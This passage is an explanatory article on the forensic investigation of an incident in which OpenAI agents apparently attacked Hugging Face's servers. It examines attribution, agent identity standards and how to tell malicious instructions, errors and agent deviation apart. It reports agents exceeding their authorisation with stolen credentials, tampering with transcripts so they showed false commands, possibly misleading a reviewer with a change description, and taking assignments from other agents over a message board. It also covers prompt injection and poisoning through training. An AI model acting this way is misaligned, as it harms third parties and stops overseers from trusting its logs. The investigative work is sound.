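The matching credentials suggested a link but could have been a coincidence, because two unrelated attackers can find the same exposed password. Hugging Face then reported that it had found two more matches in its own investigation: the network name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These made a coincidence implausible, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

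| Record | Who had it | What it contained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Activity on its servers and the credentials used | Who was behind the credentials |
| Logs from the outside machine | Hugging Face | Commands that the agents had run | The agents' original task |
| Messages between agents | OpenAI | Requests, stolen credentials and shared files | Reliable names for the senders |
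| Agent transcripts | OpenAI | Instructions, written reasoning and commands | Some of the activity, and a time for each action |

The two companies also corrected their descriptions of the incident as they learned more. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services.

### Separating 700 agents from 1,200

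OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which weren't involved in the attack. Until early July, many of them had shared one credential for the server that supplied their software packages, so a login there didn't show which agent had logged in. Agents had also turned the server into a message board, where they chose their own names and anyone could post under any name.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. To work out which agent had done what without relying on the names, they searched the agents' transcripts for the point at which each message was written. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and identified the likely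 agent behind 6 more, leaving one untraced. If agents missing from their collection had written 5% of the messages, a sample of this size would contain at most one untraced message only about 4% of the time.

OpenAI chose the first collection of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and it contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The later collection of about 1,300 came mostly from a simpler search for any transcript that mentioned the message board's location. An investigator who collects only records that look suspicious can evidently miss most of an incident.

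About 1,200 agents had used the board. To identify the attackers, the team had an AI model read every transcript and mark agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly supported the attack, such as by searching the web for exposed credentials. The model marked roughly 700. This definition of an attacker is broad, so the figure doesn't mean that 700 agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

The count also depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the reading. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the same model powered about 5% of the agents involved, while an unreleased research model powered the rest. They checked some of GPT-5.6 Sol's work by hand but couldn't rule out errors or deliberate deception. Using an unrelated model as well and comparing the two lists would have been better.

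At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, because agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. The cases the team found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up were visible, but more skilful tampering could have escaped notice.

The transcripts also did not record when individual actions happened. The team estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked a clock. In a test against known times, the estimates were typically off by 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours, which would be far too much to match an action to an entry in Hugging Face's logs.

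OpenAI's own report says that agents using another internal model attacked OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, and that this attack was not part of the chain of events that compromised Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not check that claim, which concerns events after the period they investigated.

### Separate identities for agents

The obvious remedy is to give every agent its own login. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence considered this in a February 2026 concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Its questions include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to link an agent's actions in a log to the person who authorised them. The paper sets no requirements but discusses existing standards that could provide part of the solution.

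SPIFFE gives a running program a short-lived, signed identity instead of a stored password. A company still has to decide what counts as one program. If every copy of a coding agent gets the identity "coding-agent", the company has made another shared account.

OAuth is a standard that lets people give an app limited access to their accounts. With an extension, a login token can name both a user and the program acting for that user. A code server could then record that agent session 812 pushed a change on behalf of A, where today it might record only A. The token can also list earlier programs in a chain, such as when one agent hands part of its task to another.

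Such a list covers only the handovers that go through the official system. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Those assignments went through the message board, so the agents' tokens would not have recorded them. Hugging Face would not have seen the tokens anyway, because the agents logged in there with other people's credentials.

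Replacing a shared password is also not enough if the server allows access without one. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new agents on 5 and 6 July, days before the break-in. On 8 July an agent wrote in its reasoning that it could browse the package server "without auth" (without logging in).

### Instruction, error or the agent's own deviation

Suppose the agent that removed the force limit had its own identity, and the push log tied its session to A. The investigator would know which program made the change and who was responsible for it, but not why it happened. A may have asked for the change, the agent may have misunderstood a harmless request, or the agent may have deliberately gone beyond its instructions, for instance to make a failing test pass. The login record is identical in all three cases, so the investigator needs the session log.

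| Evidence in the session log | Malicious instruction | Error | Agent's own deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ask for the harm, perhaps in disguise | Ask for something else, or are unclear | Ask for something else, or forbid the change |
| Written reasoning | Treats the change as the task | Contains a mistaken belief | Acknowledges that the change is outside the task |
| Description of the change | Matches the request | Honest but wrong | May be misleading |

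An agent may follow instructions that did not come from A, because it also reads files, web pages and bug reports, and somebody else can hide a command in one of them. If the log contains only what A typed, an agent that obeys a planted command could appear to have deviated from A's instructions on its own.

A careful insider would also avoid asking for the harm directly. They could give the agent an instruction that an honest engineer might also write, such as "stop the arm cutting out under heavy loads", knowing that the agent tends to solve such problems by deleting the limit that triggers the cutout.

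An investigator can rerun an agent's session, which isn't possible with a human suspect. If the agent deletes the limit in 12 of 20 repeats, the request predictably causes the harm, and it matters whether A had tried it before. If the agent never deletes it, something else in the original session may have mattered. But an agent that deletes the limit in 10% of runs still has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of leaving it alone in all 20. The test needs the exact model version, instructions and files, and a co-author line omits most of these. Wijk and colleagues couldn't test the main model in the Hugging Face case this way because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

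The records in that case still fit the explanation that the agents deviated from their instructions on their own better than they fit the alternatives. Their instructions were to solve each task using one specified flaw, and nothing public suggests that a person told them to attack Hugging Face. A simple misunderstanding doesn't fit well either, since one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

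Human error contributed to the attack, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Instructions from other agents also contributed. An AI classifier assessed 100 agents that joined during the hour when the most agents did, and found that 25 had joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated these messages as legitimate orders.

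Evidence of concealment can be ambiguous too. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". From a human employee, that description would be good evidence of an attempt to deceive. But a later AI review noted that other agents had approved the change and that this agent may have thought the repository's owner had approved it too. An agent's written reasoning also may not reflect what caused its action.

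None of these records shows why the model was inclined to behave this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs. The work at OpenAI did not cover that question, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how the main model was trained. An insider could exploit this gap by planting a harmful tendency during training. In the session log, the resulting behaviour would look like the agent's own deviation, and only the training records could link it to a person. Nothing public suggests that this happened at OpenAI.
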